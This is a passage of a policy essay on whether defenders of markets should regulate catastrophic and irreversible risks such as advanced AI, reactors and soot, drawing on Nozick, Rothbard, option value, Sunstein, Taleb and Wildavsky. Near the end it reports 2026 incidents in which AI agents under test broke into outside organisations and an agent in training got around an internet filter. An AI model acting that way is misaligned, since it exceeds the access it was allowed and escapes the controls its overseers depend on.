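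The principle also covers harms that few people would call catastrophic. Shavell mentions nightclub fires, which can cost more than the club is worth, and the same reasoning supports compulsory car insurance. By contrast, a large developer could afford to pay for the deaths of the 60 patients killed by faulty hospital software, so ordinary liability may be enough there. The principle applies to any harm that the responsible firm could not pay for, whether or not AI causes it. It justifies acting before the harm occurs, but the aim is still the level of care that a firm would choose if it could pay for everything. A precaution that prevents $500 million of expected harm is worth up to $500 million, and a firm's inability to pay is no reason to spend more.

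The principle also calls for closer control of poor developers than of rich ones with equally dangerous models, because poor developers have less to lose. California does the reverse by exempting developers with lower revenue from most of its duties. The exemption spares small companies paperwork, and few of them can afford to train a frontier model. But a start-up could train one with investors' money before it had any revenue, and it might then have little left to pay damages.

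## Risks imposed on people who have not consented

Unlike smokers, most people endangered by a reactor or an AI system have not chosen the risk. They could object that nobody asked them, even if the firm responsible could pay for any accident and so had good reason to be careful. If this lack of consent is what separates technological disasters from ordinary market harms, the reason for controlling them is to protect people's rights, and the expected death toll matters less.

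The argument should appeal to defenders of markets, since a market trade needs the consent of both sides. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, who examined the argument most closely, was one of them. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a state that does little more than enforce contracts and protect people from force, theft and fraud, and it includes a long chapter on when people may put others at risk.

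### Asking first or paying afterwards

Nozick pictures each person's rights as a boundary others may not cross without permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* traces this to the idea that people lead separate lives. Someone may sensibly accept pain today for a greater benefit to herself next year. But if she suffers for someone else's benefit, she gets nothing that makes up for her loss.

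In Nozick's view, people may do anything to themselves, or consent to others doing it to them, unless they owe it to a third party not to. On this view, if a smoker really chose to smoke, smoking violates only the rights of people who breathe the smoke second-hand. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, requires consent to be "clearheaded and informed". Many teenage smokers' consent probably doesn't meet that standard, since Gruber found that far fewer of them quit than expected to.

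The law could instead let people cross a boundary and pay afterwards. Nozick counts a victim as fully compensated if the payment leaves her no worse off than if nobody had crossed the boundary. He thinks full compensation is often not enough, partly because it divides the gains unfairly. Suppose a film company would pay up to $10,000 to use a house for a day, and the owner would accept $2,000. If the company needs her permission, they will agree on a price between those amounts. If it can move in and compensate her later, she gets $2,000 and the company keeps the remaining $8,000 gain.

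Nozick puts more weight on fear. Someone who hears that a man broke his arm and collected $2,000 may think him lucky. But if a stranger tells her that he might break her arm next month and will pay her $2,000 if he does, she will spend the month afraid, even if he offers $500 more than full compensation. If the law allowed assault as long as the attacker compensated the victim, nobody would compensate the people who feared an attack but were never attacked. Nozick would therefore ban acts that people fear even when they expect full compensation. His argument doesn't cover taking someone's car for a while and paying for the inconvenience, because that doesn't frighten people in the same way.

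Nozick also does not want to ban every boundary crossing without prior consent. People would then live with the risk of punishment for accidents. Sometimes nobody can ask the victim for consent, because she has taken a vow of silence in a monastery or because nobody knows in advance who the victim will be. Banning all such acts would sacrifice their benefits. The most efficient rule would allow any act that people don't fear whenever getting consent beforehand would cost more than compensating them afterwards. Nozick thought this rule would allow too many acts with only slight benefits, but he admitted he had no precise principle to replace it.

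An AI developer can't ask eight billion people for their consent, and it may expect its product to benefit them greatly. Under the efficient rule, both facts count in favour of letting it proceed, so the case against doing so depends on people's fear or on harm that nobody could compensate.

### Driving and Russian roulette

Rights are hard to apply to risk, because an act either violates a right or doesn't, while risk comes in degrees. If any chance of harm violates a right, nobody may drive a car or fly a plane over a town. But if only actual harm violates a right, a man may play Russian roulette on a stranger, and nobody may stop him before the gun fires.

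Nozick considered forbidding risks whose expected harm exceeds a fixed limit. But his tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If a life is worth $9 million, a one-in-900-million chance of death is an expected harm of one penny, so a limit of a penny would forbid almost every activity outside the home. A higher limit would let people impose expected harms greater than a penny, even though they may not steal one. Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way to set the limit.

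Nozick then listed three ways to treat a risky act. The law can forbid it, allow it if the person responsible pays anyone he harms, or allow it if he pays everyone he puts at risk. Nozick thought the last option was the fairest, but working out and collecting the payments would be enormously expensive. The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, since everyone gains the freedom to do the same. Nozick objected that a child who dies from such a risk never gets that benefit.

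When the law forbids a risky act, Nozick thinks the people it protects should sometimes compensate the person it restricts. If they stop an epileptic from driving, they should contribute to the cost of his taxis, because driving is a normal part of life and he might never have hurt anyone. They owe nothing to a man who wants to play Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who wants to use a "very risky but efficient" process near their homes, provided the manufacturer has other ways to make a living.

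An AI developer looks much more like the manufacturer than the epileptic. Nozick's libertarianism therefore allows people to stop a dangerous project before it has hurt anybody, without paying its owner for the lost profit. He didn't say how dangerous the project must be. A review of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* in the libertarian magazine *Reason* illustrated this problem with a machine on its owner's land that probably won't blow up but could destroy the whole neighbourhood. It left readers to decide, as a "very strenuous" exercise, whether Nozick's answer was justified.

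The victim's fear can't be what separates wrongful risks from permissible ones. In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith imagines a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping victim who never learns of it. She feels no fear and comes to no harm, yet he has plainly wronged her. Similarly, a developer who trained a dangerous system in secret would frighten nobody but could still wrong the people put at risk.

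Using fear as the criterion would separate the test cases roughly as a defender of markets wants, since people tend to fear reactors more than exhaust fumes. But Nozick wondered whether people who grew up among random assaults would learn to tolerate them, and he conceded that his explanation would then not be deep. People may have become used to polluted air in the same way. The economist Murray Rothbard, an anarchist who thought private firms could do everything the state does, raised a different objection in 1977. He wrote that once fear of other people's risky activities justifies force, "the sky is the limit" (quoted in Warren).

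Warren adds that Nozick also dealt with unknown risks. In his account, a private protection agency grows into a state partly by banning methods of private justice that it has too little information to trust. If ignorance is reason enough for a ban, a government could stop almost any new technology as soon as someone invents it.

### A threshold for each person

The simplest fix is to limit the right to large risks. Smith tests this with a threshold of one in 500,000. Suppose a man picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at a stranger. His chance of killing her is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold. Smith thinks a bystander could still use force to stop him.

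A threshold also does not account for how many people face the risk. In an example Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then face a one-in-1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, where a million people would each face a one-in-a-million chance. Under a threshold set between these two risks, the river is the better choice, although somebody downstream will probably be harmed.

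The same flaw appears in the test cases. A power station whose soot kills 20 people a year in a region of 20 million gives each resident a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, which is below the threshold. An AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would also pass, although the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. If the chance of an AI disaster is several per cent, as some people believe, AI fails the threshold and the power station still passes. That result depends on counting each source separately. The total risk from outdoor air pollution is far above the threshold, but no single chimney or exhaust pipe accounts for much of it.

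McCarthy's own solution is that every risk, however small, infringes a right, but a good enough reason can justify the infringement. For example, a dying man may take medicine from someone else's store if he has no time to ask. Smith replies that because a toaster has a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills the neighbours, a wish for toast would have to outweigh their rights, and that rights so easily outweighed aren't worth much. McCarthy's solution also brings back the weighing of benefits against harms that a theory of rights was supposed to limit.

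### A price for the risk

Paying everyone at risk, as Soares proposes for AI, avoids the threshold because the payment can shrink with the probability. But it doesn't replace consent, for the reason Nozick gave about the division of gains. Suppose an AI project with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would earn its developer $1 trillion. Compensating everyone at $9 a person would take $72 billion and leave the developer $928 billion. People with the right to refuse might have held out for a much larger share.

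Warren objects that without consent there is no market price, so somebody has to decide on a just price. Nozick even seems to treat compensation as adequate when the person refuses it. Warren quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who argued that paying an agreed price makes an exchange permissible, whereas compensation only makes up for a wrong already done. On Barnett's view, the developer owes the $9 for violating a right, and paying it doesn't buy permission to go ahead.

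The developer might answer that people would have agreed if it could have asked them. Warren accepts that this reasoning can be sensible when consent is impossible, as when a doctor treats an unconscious airline passenger. It is much less convincing for AI, because many of the people at risk are conscious and some have already refused.

### Waiting for an overt threat

Rothbard's alternative was to ignore probabilities and look at what a person is doing. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), he insisted that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" and take the form of an overt act before anyone may use force against it. He was thinking of cases like Prohibition, whose supporters had argued that drinking made crime more likely.

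This rule handles the standard examples well. Aiming a revolver at a stranger is an overt threat even if nearly all the revolvers on the table are empty, while making toast is not. Warren defends a similar rule, under which people may defend themselves against "aggressive action" but not against everything that raises the chance of harm. For example, they may resist an armed robber trying to enter the house but may not break up a group of known robbers who have met for pizza.

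Warren concedes that the rule doesn't obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. Training a powerful AI system is much closer to an experiment than to a robbery. The engineers don't mean to attack anyone, and if the system later attacked someone, its first overt act might come too late for anyone to respond. Applied strictly, Rothbard's condition would protect the developer until the system was already breaking into computers or helping someone release a virus.

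Even strong defenders of rights often make an exception for disasters. Warren describes a Professor Evil who has built a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button, and notes that natural-rights theorists disagree about whether to allow an exception for such cases. Nozick declined to settle whether rights hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". Such an exception would single out catastrophes because of their size, regardless of whether anyone had consented. In Warren's version the catastrophe must also be imminent, so the exception would not cover a developer whose most dangerous system is still years away.

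### How surprising the harm would be

Smith keeps the idea of a threshold but measures risk differently. He calls an outcome normal if it would need no special explanation, even if it is very unlikely. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers is improbable, but nobody asks how it could have come up. The bullet likewise has to be in some chamber, so the stranger's death would need no further explanation. But if a neighbour dies because someone made toast, people will ask what was wrong with the wiring and why the fire spread.

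He ranks the ways things could go from most to least normal. The risk an action poses to a person depends on how far down the ranking the first case in which it harms her is. Russian roulette harms her in a case at the very top, however many revolvers there are, so its risk is always at the maximum, while the first case in which making toast harms her is far down. On this view, people have a right that others not expose them to harm that would be too normal a result.

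The measure also changes the verdict on the river example. If people downstream use the water and some could easily swallow a harmful dose, everyone there faces the maximum risk, and dumping the chemical violates a million people's rights. If a high fence and a trespass law keep people away from the water, an injury would need explaining, and the dumping may violate nobody's rights. Smith admits that some readers will reject this second conclusion when the chance that somebody gets hurt is still above 60 per cent. He allows that a right against high probabilities could exist alongside the right he proposes.

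When his proposal is applied to AI, people no longer have to agree on a number, but they still have to agree on what would be surprising, and there is no record of earlier cases to settle that. Soares and others who expect advanced AI to escape control would say that a disaster needs no special explanation, since nobody knows how to make such systems safe. Hanson thinks a disaster would take an unusual chain of events.

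Reactors probably do better on this test, because the Chernobyl disaster needed a lot of explanation, including a flawed design and a badly run safety test. Soot does worse, because chimney smoke normally reaches people's lungs and makes some of them ill. Smith doesn't discuss soot, but it closely resembles his example of a chemical in an unfenced river.

### Air pollution without consent

The consent principle is easy to apply to adults who smoke knowing the risk, because they have accepted it. It is harder to apply to fine-particle pollution, because the people who breathe it have not agreed to the danger any more than people near a reactor have.

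In *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985), Peter Railton uses pollution to criticise natural property rights of the kind John Locke defended. If people own their bodies and land, and nobody may intrude on them without permission, then soot in someone's lungs is a trespass. The theory therefore requires far stricter limits on industry than any government has imposed, even though its defenders often oppose environmental regulation. They can relax the limits by allowing intrusions that are small or have large benefits, but they must then explain why their opponents may not balance interests in the same way.

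Nozick took the second course. He thought banning all pollution would exclude too much, so society should permit a polluting activity if its benefits exceed its costs, and ideally those who benefit should pay those who suffer. Airlines, for example, might pay to soundproof houses near an airport and then compensate the owners for any remaining loss in value. When a polluter does 20 cents of damage to every person in the country, nobody will bother to sue, so he suggested letting lawyers sue on behalf of everyone. This approach is close to the ordinary economics of externalities, and it no longer requires consent.

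Rothbard avoided the conclusion another way, arguing in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982) that invisible gases and particles are not an aggression unless someone proves beyond reasonable doubt that they harmed a particular victim. The evidence on fine particles comes from large populations and rarely shows whose smoke killed a particular person, so most soot polluters would go unpunished. The same standard of proof would rule out action on AI before a disaster.

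In *Libertarianism, Climate Change, and Individual Responsibility* (2022), the philosopher Olle Torpman argues that a person's greenhouse gas emissions cross other people's boundaries even if they do no harm by themselves. He thinks others implicitly consent to the emissions people need to survive, but that any further emissions violate rights unless the emitter offsets them. The same rule would seem to cover exhaust fumes from an unnecessary drive, but these are harder to offset because cleaner air in another city doesn't help the people who breathed the fumes. A developer who created a risk of extinction could in theory offset it by removing an equal risk, for instance from engineered viruses, since both fall on everyone, but would have great trouble showing that the two risks were equal.

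| Rule | Soot from one power station | Nuclear reactor | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk without consent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No risk above one in 500,000 per person | Usually allowed | Depends on the plant | Depends on disputed odds |
| No overt threat (Rothbard) | Allowed unless a victim can prove the cause | Allowed | Allowed until the system attacks |
| No harm that would be a normal result (Smith) | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Disputed |

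Fried's idea of a shared pool of risks better separates AI from car exhaust. Most adults drive or ride in vehicles, so they impose on others roughly the risk they accept. Only a few companies build frontier AI systems, and the billions of people they may endanger impose no similar risk in return. Many of those people use AI, but someone who accepts the risk of bad advice from a chatbot hasn't agreed to a danger to her neighbours. But reciprocity does not separate AI from a coal-fired power station, which also belongs to one company and harms people who own nothing like it.

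A defender of markets who justifies strict control of AI by lack of consent must also accept strict control of power-station soot, because the people who breathe it haven't consented either. Some libertarians would accept this, but anyone who rejects it needs a reason other than consent for treating the two risks differently.

### Victims whom nobody can compensate

Catastrophes might still differ from ordinary market harms because nobody can compensate the victims afterwards. Nozick noted that if an injury can't be compensated, allowing it only with compensation amounts to forbidding it. Death seems to be such an injury, since no payment leaves the dead person as well off as before.

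But people who die from soot or in car crashes can't be compensated either. Nozick's partial solution was to let people benefit from the payment while they are alive. Suppose the law awards $9 million to the estate of anyone killed by a risky activity. A person with a one-in-100,000 chance of dying that way could sell the right to the award to a company for up to $90. The company buys many such rights and collects the award when one of the sellers is killed. The victims still die, but everyone receives some money in advance for bearing the risk.

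Compensation after the harm works for soot, and for a reactor accident if the polluter or its insurer can pay. It fails for extinction, as insurance does, because nobody would be left to pay or collect the award. The remaining option is Soares's payments in advance, which face the objections to a compulsory price.

This argument distinguishes extinction from every ordinary market harm, and it doesn't require any view about people who will never be born, a subject on which contractualists and Parfit disagree. But it does much less to distinguish smaller disasters from ordinary harms. If an AI disaster killed a million people, their families, the courts and most insurers would survive, and the main obstacle to compensation would be the developer's lack of money. Compensation would be easier still after a cyberattack that killed 51 people, so the argument gives no support to the threshold in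 the American state laws.

Nozick's reasoning also leaves open how to treat small probabilities. It forbids an injury that someone will certainly cause and cannot compensate for. If it forbade every chance of such an injury, the particle accelerator Posner discusses would have to close. To allow the accelerator but stop a dangerous AI project, a government would have to decide what chance of extinction people must accept without being asked.

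## Harms that cannot be undone

Extinction would leave nobody to compensate and nobody to learn from the mistake. Markets depend on that kind of learning. A firm that sells a bad product loses customers or pays damages, and its rivals try not to repeat the error. Governments learn from mistakes too. Congress first required proof that medicines were safe after a poisonous one had killed more than 100 people. This trial and error works only if people can still correct each error after it happens. Defenders of markets, who often trust trial and error more than any official's forecast, therefore have a reason to treat uncorrectable errors differently.

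Irreversible harms are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, since a death from smoking is as permanent as a death in a nuclear accident. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that all losses are irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. It is more useful to ask whether people can still change the decision that caused the harm. Nobody could bring back the first smokers who died of lung cancer, but their deaths provided evidence that helped later smokers to quit and governments to tax cigarettes.

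### What it is worth to wait

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how it affects irreversible projects. Their example was wild land that nobody could restore after building on it, but the reasoning also applies to new technologies.

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 this year if a company releases it now. Next year it is equally likely to bring a further benefit of 100 or cause a permanent loss of 80. If nobody can withdraw the technology, releasing it now is worth 10 + 50 − 40 = 20 on average. If society waits a year and research reveals which outcome to expect, it gives up the 10 but avoids the possible loss, so waiting is worth 50 on average. If the company can release the technology now and withdraw it before it does any damage,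 releasing it now is worth 60 on average.

| Choice | This year | Next year, if good | Next year, if bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no way back | 10 | 100 | −80 | 20 |
| Wait until the truth is known | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Release, and withdraw if bad | 10 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

This supports the defender of markets on ordinary products. If a company can withdraw a bad product in time, a regulator who makes everyone wait reduces the value by 10. If the company cannot withdraw it, the value of release drops to 20 and waiting is much better.

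An analyst who replaces the uncertain future with its average, a gain of 10, undervalues waiting because she assumes that people will know no more next year than they do today. She values releasing now at 20 and waiting at only 10, when waiting is actually worth 50. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as a notional tax on acting now, equal to what the information is worth to someone who has waited. In the example the tax is 50 − 10 = 40, which reduces the value of release from 20 to −20. This is 30 below the analyst's figure for waiting, the same as the true difference between waiting and releasing (50 − 20).

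The tax is never negative, but waiting can still be the wrong choice. If the technology yielded 50 this year instead of 10, releasing it would be worth 60 and waiting would still be worth 50, so society should release it even though it can't be withdrawn. Fisher and Hanemann quote the 1974 article as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a project, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

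A correct calculation of expected value includes option value, because it has to account for the decisions people will make once they know more. The defender of markets can therefore use option value to argue for controlling AI without adopting a new principle, provided she also applies it to any other product that nobody could withdraw.

### When only release reveals the truth

The case for waiting assumes that people will learn something while they wait. OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that there is nothing to gain from delay if it cannot resolve the ignorance. Suppose that only release would show whether the technology is good. After a year's wait, society would know no more than before, and its best choice would still be to release the technology, for an average gain of 10. Waiting is then worth 10, while releasing now is worth 20. On this reasoning, a pause in AI development is worthwhile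 only if researchers can use the time to learn things that would otherwise come to light too late.

In an interview quoted by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sam Altman accepted that the risks of AI are real but said the only appropriate way to address them "is to ship product and learn". Fisher and Hanemann faced a similar argument about wild land, and replied that whether people must develop land to learn more depends on what they are unsure about. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study a forest's plants for medical uses without clearing the forest.

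AI raises questions of both kinds. A company learns how people will use a chatbot mainly by letting them use it, but it can test before release whether a model gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon. It is less clear how to learn whether a much more capable system would escape control. Tests on today's models may not answer that question, and releasing the more capable system to find out could be a mistake that nobody can correct.

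Even if people can learn about a technology only by releasing it, they may not need to release it everywhere. In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano (2010) assume that developing more of a resource raises the chance of learning. Drilling deeper is more likely to show whether there is oil, and felling more of a forest gives more information about which species would die out. In their model, the best choice is often to develop only part of the resource. If information might also arrive without any development, the possibility of testing can even increase how much of the resource survives.

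Suppose the company in the example releases the technology to a tenth of its users and learns from them whether it is dangerous. The trial yields a benefit of 1 this year, and next year either everyone benefits or a tenth of the damage occurs. The trial is worth 1 + 50 − 4 = 47, more than twice as much as full release. But if a tenth of the users could cause the whole disaster, as someone with an engineered virus might, the expected loss is 40 instead of 4 and the trial is worth only 11. That is less than full release, because society takes the whole risk for a tenth of this year's benefit.

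### Limited testing by law

Guerreiro and colleagues ask how a regulator should use trials of this kind. In their model, neither the regulator nor the AI developer knows how much harm a system will do to outsiders. The developer can release the system to everyone at once or test it on a limited group. A larger group is more likely to reveal the harm, and a large enough group is certain to reveal it.

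Left alone, the developer releases too readily because it counts only the harm it suffers itself. Suppose a system is worth $10 to each of 1,000 users, and each person's use harms all the users and the developer equally. Society gains only if each use does less than about one cent of harm per person, since one user's $10 has to outweigh the harm to 1,001 people. The developer would release the system even if each use did $9 of harm to each person.

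The developer also chooses larger tests than a regulator would. Suppose a test with 10,000 people would be certain to reveal the harm, and the chance of revealing it rises with the square root of the number of testers. If the regulator prefers a test with 2,500 people, that test has a 50% chance of revealing the harm. A developer who values learning twice as highly as the regulator does, relative to the cost of each tester, would use all 10,000.

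Economists' standard remedy is to make the developer pay for the damage. In the model, this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but it fails if the developer is more optimistic. A developer who is convinced his system is harmless expects to pay nothing, whatever the tax rate. The regulator could instead charge him in advance based on her own estimate of the risk, but she would have to adjust the charge for his beliefs, so he could lower it by pretending to be more worried than he was. This problem would remain even if the developer were rich enough to pay for all the damage.

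Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control the quantity in two stages. She first approves the system or limits the number of people who may test it, and then uses the results to decide whether to allow full release or order the developer to withdraw it. Financial regulators already do something similar. In 2015, the British Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on small groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach.

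The model suits a misleading chatbot much better than a catastrophe. It assumes that harm grows with the number of users, and that a system does no further damage once the developer withdraws it. A company can shut down a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the chatbot's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can keep a copy. The model also measures outcomes using society's beliefs about the risk, which the regulator shares. If the developer's optimism is correct, the two-stage rule blocks systems that would have done more good than harm, as a critic of regulation would expect.

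### Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm

Sunstein turned option value into advice for governments in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should be willing to pay something to keep the ability to prevent an irreversible loss when they are unsure of its timing, size and likelihood. His separate principle for catastrophic harm concerns the worst case.

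His main example is climate change. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits for proof of serious damage may be too late to prevent it. Cutting emissions early keeps more choices open. The equivalent for AI might be a register of large developers, or a rehearsed procedure for shutting down a dangerous system. Either would be a small burden if the danger proved small, and would let a government act quickly if it proved large. Halting development would also keep choices open, but would require a much larger sacrifice.

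Sunstein also gives the best objection to his own principle, which is that precautions cause irreversible losses too. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project for five years, people get the oil later than they would have, and that delay can't be undone. A power company that replaces its coal plants can't recover the money if warming turns out to be mild. A regulator who acts to prevent one permanent loss may be accepting another, and she can't use the principle to determine which is larger.

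The objection applies strongly to AI because its benefits may include medical discoveries. If a one-year pause delayed a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year, the resulting deaths would be as permanent as those in any disaster. If only people now alive count, the pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by one in 80,000 to save as many lives as were lost through the delay. Someone who fears that AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction may think the pause would probably achieve this, but only if she expects a year of research to remove some of the danger.

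A government that pauses a technology for too long can end the pause later, but it cannot reverse extinction. Ending the pause may be politically difficult, especially if companies or officials have come to depend on it.

Sunstein finds a second meaning of irreversibility in environmental ethics. When a species dies out, people lose something different in kind from other goods, which more of those goods cannot replace. He does not claim that a species is infinitely valuable, or that this kind of loss calls for any particular rule. This meaning helps explain why extinction seems different from a large bill for damages, but it doesn't establish how much a regulator should spend to avoid extinction.

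### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, rejects this weighing of costs when the danger is ruin. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), he, Read and colleagues define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery and argue that the average loss is a poor guide for anyone who faces the risk repeatedly.

A gambler who keeps staking everything on a bet that is favourable on average can still be almost certain to go bankrupt. Suppose each round has a 60 per cent chance of doubling her money and a 40 per cent chance of losing it all. Each bet turns $1 into $1.20 on average, and after ten rounds the average outcome is about six times her original stake. But she has a 99.4 per cent chance of being bankrupt by then, and the average is high only because she has a 0.6 per cent chance of having multiplied her money by 1,024.

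The same thing happens with a small yearly risk. If a technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing ruin each year, the chance of ruin within a century is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and within 500 years it exceeds 99 per cent. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that society should not accept any risk of global ruin in exchange for ordinary benefits, and that anyone who proposes an activity that might carry such a risk must prove it safe. They would leave local harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, including those from small-scale nuclear power, because a reactor accident damages only one region.

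The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if society keeps taking the same risk. If people face a 1 per cent chance of ruin only once, the total risk stays at 1 per cent. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest against a technology whose danger lasts, and weaker if safety research can reduce the danger quickly. Whether the danger lasts also determined the value of protection in Thorstad's model.

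Critics often object that nothing is perfectly safe, so the rule would forbid everything. According to the paper, someone who crosses a road risks only his own life, while the rule covers ruin on a global scale. That answer doesn't address technologies that could also protect humanity. A ban on advanced AI might remove one route to extinction but leave people less able to stop a pandemic. If allowing a technology and banning it both carry some chance of ruin, a rule against any such chance excludes both options, and the regulator has to compare probabilities.

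The paper has drawn the most criticism for applying its argument to genetically modified crops. Taleb and his co-authors argue that modified plants can spread beyond anyone's control, and that farmers across the world may come to depend on a few of them. They consider traditional breeding slow and local enough for its errors to stay small.

Critics reply that Taleb's argument does not explain how a modified maize plant would ruin the world. Plant breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and farmers in many countries grow the resulting varieties without comparable alarm. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by the US National Academies, found no greater risk to human health from modified crops than from conventional ones. Taleb could say that a few decades of safe harvests cannot rule out a rare disaster, but the same is true of conventional wheat.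 Banning modified crops also does harm if it keeps a more nutritious rice from children who lack vitamin A.

The argument justifies singling out a technology only if there is a plausible way for its harm to spread. Advanced AI meets this condition better than maize does, because software can be copied across the world in minutes and people are already testing models for the ability to break into computers. Experts still dispute whether this could lead to ruin, and the compound arithmetic cannot settle that question.

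### Recovery instead of prediction

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that trying to prevent every error makes people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means recovering from dangers that nobody predicted. He objected to rules that forbid any trial without a guarantee against error. People learn what is safe largely by trying things, so such rules also prevent them from discovering safer ways to live.

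Wildavsky's argument depends on how little anyone knows in advance. Suppose there are 100 conceivable dangers, one of which will happen. It costs $1 million to guard against each and $20 million to repair the damage from the one that happens. Guarding against them all costs $100 million, while a reserve of $20 million is enough to deal with any one of them. Wealth, knowledge and good communications help with many different dangers, and he feared that spending on imagined ones would use up these general defences.

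Wildavsky also pointed out that safety and danger often come together. Jogging raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it for the rest of the day, so someone who avoids the first risk also gives up the protection. He accepted anticipation for dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent. He preferred resilience where people know little, while most supporters of precaution draw the opposite conclusion from ignorance.

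The example of the reserve also shows the limit of Wildavsky's argument. If one of the 100 dangers would kill everybody, no reserve could repair the harm, and resilience would offer no protection. His argument is strong for disasters that leave most people and institutions in place, however terrible they are for the victims, but it cannot show that society should learn about extinction by trial and error.

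Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply much the same reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that people will control AI as a tool and that its effects will arrive over decades, not that it is harmless or unimportant. They compare it to electricity and the internet. Researchers may improve models quickly, but hospitals, banks and factories take much longer to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This would give governments time to observe problems and correct them.

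Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that help whether or not their forecast is right. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so better email filters may protect people more than restrictions on the AI model that writes it. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few approved companies because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed.

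The argument that slow adoption limits harm is convincing for harms that arise when customers use a product, such as a hospital relying on bad software. Slow adoption gives less protection against an accident during development, since a system under test can do damage before anybody has bought it. Whether resilience is enough in that case depends on whether the first accidents are small.

### Whether small failures come first

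Steamboats are a partly encouraging example. On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, leaving about 150 passengers dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law that year, but it did not define a safe boiler. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and many people who understood boilers had a financial interest in building them.

In July 1852 at least 70 people died on the steamboat Henry Clay, which had been racing a rival on the Hudson River with about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats. Congress passed a much stricter law 33 days later, requiring inspectors to test boilers under water pressure and pilots and engineers to hold licences. But enforcement remained uneven, and in 1865 a badly repaired boiler exploded on the overcrowded Sultana, killing an estimated 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service with uniform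 qualifications for inspectors.

Trial and error eventually worked, but it took 33 years after the first law, and thousands of people died. Some of that delay was avoidable. The historian John Burke recounts in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) that the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to study boiler explosions experimentally in the 1830s. Congress could have used more of the findings without waiting for another explosion.

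The country could tolerate learning slowly because an exploding boiler destroyed only one boat. Steamboats also did not become much more powerful between one accident and the next law. AI systems do, so the system that causes the second accident may be far more capable than the one that caused the first.

Several AI accidents in 2026 gave warning. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

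Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October.

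According to Axios, a US senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House accord of September was voluntary, and neither of the other steps imposed a binding duty on developers.

These events support Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because the failures were small enough for the companies to study and respond to. But slow adoption offers limited protection, because the systems did the damage during testing and training. The September escape also shows that a company can take a warning seriously and still fail to prevent the next accident.

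A run of small failures also does not show that a large one could not have come first. If small accidents were ten times as likely as a disaster, the disaster would still come first about one time in eleven. If that disaster were irreversible, it would not help that people would have had a chance to learn in the other ten cases.

### Which mistakes people can still correct

Smoking and fine particles permanently harm their victims, but a government can still protect other people by changing its policy. It can raise the cigarette tax next year, though addiction will slow the effect. If a power station closes, the soot it has already emitted leaves the air within weeks. Governments have repeated chances to act in both cases, even if they often fail to take them.

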